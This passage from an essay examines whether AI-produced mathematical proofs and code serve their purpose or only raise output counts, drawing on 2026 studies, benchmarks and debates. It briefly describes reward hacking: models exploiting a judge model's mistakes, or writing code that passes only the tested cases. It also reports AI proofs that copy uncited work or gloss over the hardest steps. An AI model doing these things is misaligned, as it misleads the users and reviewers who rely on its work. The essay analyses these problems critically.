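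Numbers are attractive partly because they are clear and everyone else uses them, but a shared number can't fit each person's circumstances. For example, someone with a bad knee should perhaps swim, which adds nothing to her step count.

The honour code that Bessis describes looks like value capture in places. He quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who wrote, "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds". Hardy treats explaining mathematics as inferior in itself, which goes beyond using theorems as a convenient way to compare careers. But by Bessis's account the capture is incomplete, since mathematicians praise teaching in private and complain about the obsession with being first. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay said the mathematicians he knew, including some very good ones, didn't seem to hold to any such code.

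A programmer might start out wanting a hospital's nurses to have a rota that works. Her employer then gives her a dashboard that tracks merged code changes. She has been captured by this metric if she comes to feel that a day without a merge was wasted, even though she spent it discovering that the hospital didn't need a feature it had asked for.

Value capture makes the effects of Goodhart's law harder to correct. Mathematicians who still want ideas will notice that only 12% of the solutions in the invented example contain one, and will look for a better measure. Those who have come to want solutions for their own sake will see that the number has risen from 100 to 1,000 and think the subject is doing better than ever. An outside observer couldn't easily prove them wrong, because people's aims do sometimes change for good reasons. A preference for solutions isn't always value capture either.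 Gowers, for instance, had a considered preference for solving problems long before AI could solve them.

### Checkable rewards in training

Premise 3, that companies optimise AI for outputs, is most literally true of training. One of the main ways to improve a model at mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its R1 model, released in January 2025. For mathematics problems with a definite answer, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and for programming problems it ran the model's code on test cases. Lean can mark proofs.

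This method suits mathematics and software engineering better than most other fields because a computer can mark huge numbers of proofs or programs cheaply. No comparable test determines whether a proof taught anyone anything or whether a new programmer could change the code next year. Developers can also train models on human ratings, or on another model's judgment of how clear an answer is. But human ratings are slow and expensive, and a model trained on another model's judgments may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, the technical problem Tao describes.

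Lean verifies every step of a proof, whereas tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour. A scheduling program might pass on 50 sample rotas and leave a ward unstaffed on the 51st, and a model can be rewarded for code that handles only the cases in the tests. Optimising for test results in software can therefore fail to produce even a program that works.

A model rewarded for correct answers can still find ideas. The reward strengthens whatever leads to a solution, and some problems may be solvable only with a new concept, as they were for people. But the reward doesn't favour an illuminating proof over an opaque one if both pass the check, and it doesn't encourage the model to make the idea easy to find.

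### Results that companies can announce

Companies also decide which successes to pursue in public. Bessis was puzzled that start-ups working on AI for pure mathematics were reportedly raising hundreds of millions of dollars, since the market for such tools is tiny. He came to think investors were paying for the prospect of a headline. AI had already beaten people at chess and Go, and a company that could say it was about to "solve mathematics" could attract investment with very few mathematicians as customers.

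Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped write the Leiden Declaration, similarly said in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. The declaration, quoted in The Next Web, warns of a "strong commercial incentive" for technology companies to overstate what their products can do.

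Mathematicians have sometimes prompted AI companies to compete. In February 2026, while OpenAI was in the middle of a record fundraising round, a team of eleven released First Proof, ten research-level questions meant to show objectively what AI could do. Bessis, who doesn't accuse the companies of anything evil, argues that they had to compete once the questions were public because none could risk being outclassed.

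He also imagined that within a year a company might put its resources into the Riemann hypothesis and produce a two-million-line Lean proof. He didn't expect events to follow this exactly, but Alpöge's proof came about seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

Bessis and Harris are inferring motives from outside, but their explanation fits OpenAI's statement that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on the progress of its models. It fits software less well, because companies sell coding tools to people who use them every day. A customer who finds that an agent's code doesn't work can cancel, even if the agent scores well on benchmarks. A theorem has no comparable customer, and Bessis similarly argues that a software company can release a program and let its users find the faults, while the only user of a formal Lean proof is "the future of mathematics".

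Doğan thinks none of this should surprise anyone. In his response in Proofs and Prompts, he writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are giant corporations that aren't bound by mathematicians' norms, and that complaining that their goals differ makes the profession look naive.

Doğan is right about the companies' aims, but people with different aims can coexist for a long time if they don't get in each other's way. Publishers have long made money from mathematics without sharing its purpose. The situation changed when companies became able to take the problems, credit and referees' time that mathematicians were using for something else. The medallists' complaint is more reasonable as a request that companies reduce the damage they cause, which people often ask of corporations. It would be naive if they had expected companies to care about understanding for its own sake.

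### What the fields themselves reward

In his stronger objection, Doğan finds it strange for a profession to reward output for decades and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". He suggests that mathematicians look first at the incentives their own institutions set up.

Gans makes the same argument about prizes. Mathematicians chose the Millennium Prize Problems and never ruled out computers. When Grigori Perelman, a recluse who had little to do with the community, solved one of the problems in 2002, they didn't object and awarded him a Fields Medal. Gans is not surprised that AI developers, who care about benchmarks more than anyone, responded to one that mathematicians had set.

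The comparison with Perelman supports the medallists' case more than Gans acknowledges. Perelman's proof was full of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years working through, so the prize had done what it was supposed to do. Nobody needed a rule requiring new ideas while it was practically impossible to solve a famous problem without them. But Gans is right that mathematicians wrote rules that rewarded only the solution.

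Doğan's objection also limits what Bessis's account can explain. Solved conjectures may have certified great ideas in a few famous cases, but most of the papers a hiring committee counts never certified one. Premise 2 therefore holds better for famous results than for ordinary careers.

The objection doesn't absolve the companies, though, because a bad incentive does more damage when output takes less effort to produce. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how far mathematicians could exploit a committee that counted papers. An ambitious mathematician might split a result into three papers, but she couldn't produce 300. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin expects language models to aggravate the worst aspects of publish-or-perish, including poor-quality mathematics and proofs that nobody has checked properly. This is a forecast, but it follows naturally from Doğan's own description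 of how universities behave.

Universities and journals can change what they reward without a company's permission, and Tao wants them to give less weight to being first and more to explaining and refereeing. Software firms have even more freedom, since an employer that rewards programmers for the number of changes they merge can stop doing so next month. An individual university department has less freedom, because its students will apply for jobs at other universities, which may still judge applicants by how many papers they have published.

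## AI-made proofs and the work of understanding them

Mathematicians can hardly give more credit for digesting proofs until they agree on what that work involves. After someone finds a proof, the community digests it by checking, explaining and simplifying it, and by absorbing it into the rest of the subject. In his August essay, Tao works out these stages by starting with a cruder goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and correcting it four times.

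### From one stage to five

Each correction deals with a way to meet the previous goal without getting what mathematicians wanted.

1. *Generate a proof.* If this were the whole goal, wrong proofs would count. Any mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. *Verify it.* A correct proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the AI. A website that collects Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them no expert has offered to check the argument and vouch for it.
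3. *Explain it.* A clear paper achieves little if other mathematicians never take up its ideas.
4. *Gain acceptance.* Editors, referees and other researchers study the result and use it in their own work. Even then, it may survive only in research papers, in whatever form its discoverer happened to find.
5. *Canonicalise it.* Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to its neighbours and teach it to students, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

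Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College, told Fortune (2026) that to understand a result, you have to "make it fit in your brain". AI write-ups often make this harder. Tao finds their grammar and formatting close to flawless, but they tend to explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly.

Tao expects the writing in AI-made proofs to improve, but worries that it could become too smooth. Human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. When he was young, Tao wrote frustrated notes on a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Other readers may have given up, so his experience is a better argument for marking the hard steps than for leaving papers hard to read.

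Tao thinks authors and their tools can't speed up the last two stages by themselves, because other people have to accept the work. He considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage. Not every theorem needs to reach it, though. Even when people proved every theorem, most published ones never got into a textbook.

### What a tenfold rise in proofs does

Tao uses the term "proof indigestion" for what happens if the early stages speed up and the later ones don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a field produces 100 important proofs a year. Its members have time to verify 120, write up 110, referee 105 and work 100 into textbooks, so every proof gets through every stage. AI then makes one or more stages ten times as fast.

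| Stages that speed up | Generated | Verified | Explained | Accepted | In textbooks | Longest new queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Generation | 1,000 | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 880 awaiting verification |
| Generation and verification | 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 890 awaiting explanation |
| Generation, verification and explanation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 | 100 | 895 awaiting acceptance |

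The slowest stage determines how many proofs reach the textbooks, so the number stays at 100 in every row. In each of the last three rows, the total backlog grows by 900 proofs a year. Faster verification and better write-ups only change the stage at which most of that backlog builds up.

The calculation is too pessimistic in treating all proofs alike. Mathematicians could pick the best 100 of the 1,000, and a good new concept can absorb dozens of results at once, as Galois's did. But the calculation is also too optimistic, because it leaves out the time needed to choose the best proofs. If referees spent a fifth of their time sorting submissions, they could accept only 84 proofs a year instead of 105, and the textbooks would gain fewer results than before AI.

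### First Proof's second batch

The most carefully controlled evidence on the first three stages comes from First Proof, a project that put ten research questions to AI developers in February. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten more problems, which mathematicians contributed from their own research. Each problem required a non-standard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages that had never been public. In preliminary tests, several public models had 30 minutes per problem and solved none.

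The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs that university teams built on publicly available models. The systems produced 39 solutions. At least two expert referees graded each one much as they would a journal submission, without knowing which system had written it.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing grade from at least one system, meaning that referees found a solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best single system passed on six. For two more problems, a system found an approach that might work after substantial human repair. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

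Some solutions contained new ideas. On a problem about random processes, one system used a different approach from the human solution and impressed the referees. On other problems, the systems did best when the problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's earlier proof. Several solutions copied that proof's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it, which referees would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission.

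The referees also repeatedly found the fault that Tao describes. Solutions gave meticulous detail on routine steps, then handled the hardest one by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the result. Bessis quotes a similar complaint that the mathematician Daniel Litt had made after the first batch. Litt said the main ideas in correct AI solutions were "often completely unclear", whereas human authors often invented objects and terms to capture what they were doing.

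These faults make checking laborious. Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had taught the team how hard checking can be, partly because models make mistakes that no one who knew the vocabulary would make. The second batch needed at least 78 referee reports for ten problems with short proofs. At two reports each, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need 1,444 reports.

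*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) objects that AI companies helped fund First Proof and that some of their money went into research grants for the referees. Because the referees didn't know which system they were grading, they couldn't easily favour one company. But they knew that all the solutions came from AI, so blinding couldn't prevent leniency towards AI in general. The low marks for exposition and citation suggest they weren't very lenient.

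The scores go out of date quickly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a later system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems. However, a model graded the answers and counted one partial answer as a pass, so the result isn't comparable with the referees' score of seven. The finding about unclear writing may also become outdated, because it's based on models from May 2026.

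### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted papers by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A success rate of about 9% would be extraordinary for a person working through a list of open problems. Producing proofs has also become so easy that OpenAI could let the model fail on more than 3,600 problems and still publish more results than any department could referee.

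The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those three withdrawals reflect only the errors people had found within a day, so they are a poor guide to how many errors there are. More than half of the papers, roughly 400, came without Lean code. For the others, somebody still has to confirm that the code proves the theorem in the paper. Buzzard noted that by mid-November nobody had yet run the standard tests on many of them, in a post that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

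A result can pass these tests without contributing to mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formally checked theorem may not be new, and it may not matter to anyone.

In *This is normal bad work*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026) writes that OpenAI neglected duties that come with proving a theorem. She thinks an author must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She also thinks that if an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, the next author to use it should explain it better. She accuses the company of leaving out proper attribution and of splitting 372 results across 719 files, the number left after the withdrawals.

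Huiberts doesn't think this calls for a new standard. A journal would tell a human author whose paper had the same faults to revise and resubmit, and the ideas wouldn't enter the canon until the author did. Academics revise because they need the journal's approval, but OpenAI can announce its results without it, so whoever wants to use those results has to do the revising.

### Three results at different stages

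Three AI-assisted results came out on 20 November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them from most to least "digested". The first was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in a finite time with no outside force. People could read this proof, and it also had a Lean version. The second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, and its proof was readable but still incomplete, according to Torres's summary. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

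Levent Alpöge was an author of all three and used AI heavily for each, so AI use alone can't explain the difference. It probably depends more on how hard each problem was and how much work people had put into rewriting the argument. In September, Tao (2026) had praised earlier results on fluids by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who spent weeks turning AI-generated arguments into an acceptable form. Buckmaster could explain the key ideas over the phone. He and Alpöge repeatedly added small, rapidly varying corrections to a solution, using the slower parts of the flow to amplify each new correction until it dominated.

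A few days before that, Tao (2026) had warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. He thought the answer would do little for weather forecasting, where engineers already know what their simulations can and can't do, and that most of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it. The readable Euler proof suggests that people can still learn this way when AI does much of the work, provided the authors take the time.

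A readable paper can also mislead. Torres describes *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. A reader who trusts the written proof because Lean accepted the theorem may be studying a proof that Lean never checked.

### What people have learned from the Riemann proof

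Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. He wrote that he was releasing only Lean code because a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and that he had deliberately made the proof long. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", Alpöge wrote. If he is right, there is less to understand than the size of the code suggests, though someone still has to find the necessary part.

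In the first days, experts speaking publicly mainly described the proof's ingredients. On a first look, Tao thought it drew on much of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems that connect number theory with symmetry and analysis. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the past 50 years. According to Torres, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its new ideas might lead to, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling them would take years.

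Mathematicians want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about it. Experts spent years on Perelman's much shorter proof, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full explanation of this one within two weeks. The lack of an explanation so far is weak evidence that the proof will stay opaque.

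The Clay Mathematics Institute is waiting too. It called the proof historic but said that formal verification alone doesn't meet the rules for its million-dollar prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. This weakens Gans's complaint that mathematicians set prizes for solutions and then objected when machines supplied them, because the institute reads its rules as rewarding something close to Tao's fourth stage.

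Some philosophers deny that Alpöge's code is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight. That definition describes well what mathematicians want from proofs, but "empty" is too strong a word for what they have already gained. As Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, mathematicians spent a century proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on that assumption. Pagel also expects the code to contain unknown links between branches of mathematics, and calls the difficulty of getting them out "the extraction problem".

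### Clean-up and credit

*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) gives a somewhat different account of the dispute over Math Inc's sphere-packing code. Avigad, who directs an American institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, writes that the project began in early 2024, when Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, met Viazovska. Hariharan's team wrote a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language, opened the project to volunteers and welcomed AI-generated contributions, which they revised to meet their standards. So they objected to the way Math Inc finished the proof without them, not to the use of AI.

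Avigad writes that the formalisation by itself is "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The volunteers wanted to understand it better and to build a library that later projects could use. In Tao's terms, the company completed the second stage for a result that had already passed the fourth, while the volunteers were working towards the fifth.

After members of the Lean community intervened, Math Inc agreed to credit the team and promised to help bring the code up to the project's standards. This makes Bessis's account, in which the company took the prestige and left nobody a reason to tidy up, somewhat less convincing. In early spring, Avigad was cautiously optimistic but thought it too soon to judge. Cleaning up 200,000 lines is also a small job compared with what came later. Anthropic reports that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days,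 which people had expected to take years, and produced 13 million lines.

Credit caused more trouble over Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues found in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

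Poor attribution is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes a proof harder to understand. Readers can use a citation to find where an idea came from and where somebody has already explained it. Without one, they may spend weeks reconstructing an argument that has been in the literature for decades, or mistake it for the new part of the proof. The committee's verdict also shows that a handful of suitable experts can assess a major AI proof within weeks if asked, but few of the October manuscripts are likely to get that much attention.

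### Ideas that people did take up

The best-known attempt to understand an AI result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about functions built from polynomials. Squaring, for example, sends both 2 and −2 to 4, so nobody can recover the original number from the result. Squaring can't be reversed near zero either, because every interval around zero, however small, contains pairs of numbers with the same square. The conjecture said that if a polynomial function can't be reversed as a whole, there is some point near which it can't be reversed either. In July, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions.

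Anyone with the right training can check the counterexample by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao published a "digestion" on his blog to explain it. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, notes Tao's disclosure that the explanation reported thoughts obtained from AI. He compares this to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice may win a game, but only by passing on a grandmaster's moves.

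The comparison would be fair if Tao had passed on text that he couldn't judge. An expert who asks a model for ideas, decides which are right and arranges them for other people does much of an expositor's work. Readers who can now construct similar examples have gained something, whoever thought of the explanation first. Weinreich's stronger argument is that mathematicians understand best what they write up themselves, but this applies more to how much Tao learned than to how much his readers learned.

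Weinreich also reports that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week, many of them written with a lot of help from AI. People took up the counterexample very quickly, and they then had these new papers to digest as well.

Other cases are easier to interpret. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. They must have understood the proof well enough to adapt it, which takes more understanding than following it does.

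Physics World describes another Erdős problem, which people had worked on for 60 years. They had always started from Erdős's probabilistic framing, but a language model found a different approach that led to a proof less than a page long. The Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman responded by recalling Erdős's idea of "The Book", in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

AI can also speed up the checking of human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

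These examples show that people can learn from AI proofs, but not how often they do, because journalists and bloggers write about the elegant proof rather than the hundreds of manuscripts that nobody opened. Two of the clearest successes, the Jacobian counterexample and the one-page proof, were also short enough to check by hand.

### What the counts leave out

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This counts against the claim, sometimes used to play down AI's results, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer might reach by searching and which may teach people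 less than a proof.

So AI isn't succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples, at least on famous problems. In Pagel's smaller count, based on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, solutions also jumped, from about three a year between 2015 and 2025 to 13 in 2026, all of them with AI. Neither count is a good measure of insight. The Jacobian counterexample gave Tao something to explain within weeks, while the Riemann hypothesis, which is counted as a proof, may take years to explain.

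None of this evidence measures whether mathematicians understand more or less than they did before. The counts cover solutions, and First Proof's referees graded papers without testing what anyone had learned from them. Abouzaid and colleagues consider new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proofs, but have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce useful ones. Mathematicians could understand a smaller share of what has been proved and still understand more in total. A number theorist who has read Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample and knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true knows more than she did in June, even if she can't explain a page of Alpöge's proof.

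## AI-written code and the value of the software delivered

It should be easier to tell whether AI serves the purpose of software than whether it helps mathematicians understand more, because people outside software engineering use what it produces. But most studies measure what programmers do and don't measure the effects on users.

### From code to benefit

Suppose a hospital wants its scheduling program to put every trainee on a shift with a supervisor. A programmer writes the code, a colleague accepts the change, and the team releases a new version. Trainees get the supervision only once ward managers use that version. If the managers don't trust it and keep drawing up the rota by hand, the hospital gains nothing, even though all the earlier steps succeeded.

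| Link | What researchers usually count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines, files, commits, hours per task | Whether the code is correct or needed |
| Change accepted | Merged pull requests, reviewers' decisions | Whether the change helps anyone |
| Release | Published versions, new apps | How much is new in each one |
| Use | Downloads, ratings | Whether people are better off for using it |
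| Benefit | Very little | |

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses five. Studies that explicitly examine productivity rely mainly on time and output, which are near the top of the table. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer also belongs in the first row.

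### How much faster programmers work

The best-known trial of how AI affects developers' speed is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let experienced open-source developers choose their own tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting any that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

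The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. In METR's raw figures, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results are consistent with no effect. The true speed-up is probably larger. Developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests they expect a lot from it, although METR's first trial showed they can badly misjudge how much time it saves.

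A later pilot avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it can't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

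Experiments inside companies haven't settled the question either. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some experiments that randomly assigned AI to developers found significantly more merged pull requests, while others found no significant change.

### Code that passes the tests

Developers of coding models often report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and the change counts as a success if it passes a set of tests, although the people who maintain such projects expect more of a change than passing tests.

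For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even with this more generous scoring, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

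The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, so the study is stronger evidence about the test scores than about what agents can do.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that reviewers raised in real projects into a second set of tests, and reports that many AI repairs pass the original tests but fail these. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified for a different reason, explaining in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

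### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

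The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to other developers at the company whose use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that a developer with the AI use typical of April 2026 produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests as before. Other methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose when to start, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

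Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, which is a risk under Goodhart's law. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that developers weren't simply gaming the count, but AI may write longer code than a task needs, and the researchers had no way to measure what the added code accomplished.

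The researchers looked for signs of falling quality. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, but their number grew. At April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, but it is unclear whether they repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin, which suggests that they were simply busier.

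The clearest drawback was in code review. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and software took over much of the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were checking a smaller share of the changes for mistakes, so the steady revert rate is weaker evidence that quality held up. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on service failures, security flaws or how hard the code would be to maintain. Programmers also learn from reviewing code, so cognitive debt could have grown without affecting any of these figures.

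Other research on maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues cite studies in which AI-generated code added technical debt and agents' code needed more rewriting later, but also a controlled experiment by Borg and others in which developers found AI-assisted code no harder to build on. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference matters because most programs stay in use for years.

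The company was close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects. The gain also cost money, as spending on Claude Code, its main coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and more than tenfold per pull request. The study doesn't show whether the company's customers noticed any improvement.

### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) look further along the path from writing code to delivering software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compare developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from one year earlier, when undetected use of such tools was less common. They measure coding activity mainly by commits, which are sets of related changes saved with a short description.

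The study separates three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, supervised agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents complete a whole task and submit the result. The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
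| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Pull requests opened | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | Not measured | 30.5 |

The paper rounds the increases to 180% for commits and 30% for releases, so a developer makes 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases. Releases per commit therefore fall by about 54% (1.3 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.46).

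This overstates the fall somewhat, because the figure for commits includes autonomous agents and the figure for releases doesn't. Without those agents, commits rise to about 2.45 times their old level and releases to about 1.31 times, so the fall is 47%. The sums also combine autocomplete figures from people who adopted it in 2022 with agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody in the study was observed going through all three stages.

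Both headline figures are averages of individual percentages, which give an occasional programmer as much weight as a prolific one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The release figure covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so it excludes anyone who published a first program because AI made it possible.

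Some of the rise in commits may also have come from developers adopting new tools when they were about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits afterwards. That is much less than the 109% for supervised agents, so this timing could explain only part of the effect.

Even if the measured fall in releases per commit is accurate, it wouldn't prove that the extra code was wasted, because each release could just as well contain about twice as many changes. If the hospital's programmers used to issue a new version for every rule they added and now add two at a time, the nurses lose nothing. To find out whether users gained, researchers have to look at what people did with the software.

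### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at app stores. Apple's App Store received roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps in Google's app store recovered after a long decline.

The researchers added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 for Apple and Google apps, and continued to fall for Chrome extensions. Over 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

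So in software, too, the visible output can grow rapidly while a measure closer to the purpose stays flat. But that measure has large gaps. It covers only new apps, although programmers spend much of their time improving old ones. It also leaves out software that organisations build or buy for their own use, such as the hospital's scheduling program. People don't always use better software more, either. If the program produced a good rota at the first attempt, the ward managers would spend less time using it.

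### Why the gains shrink

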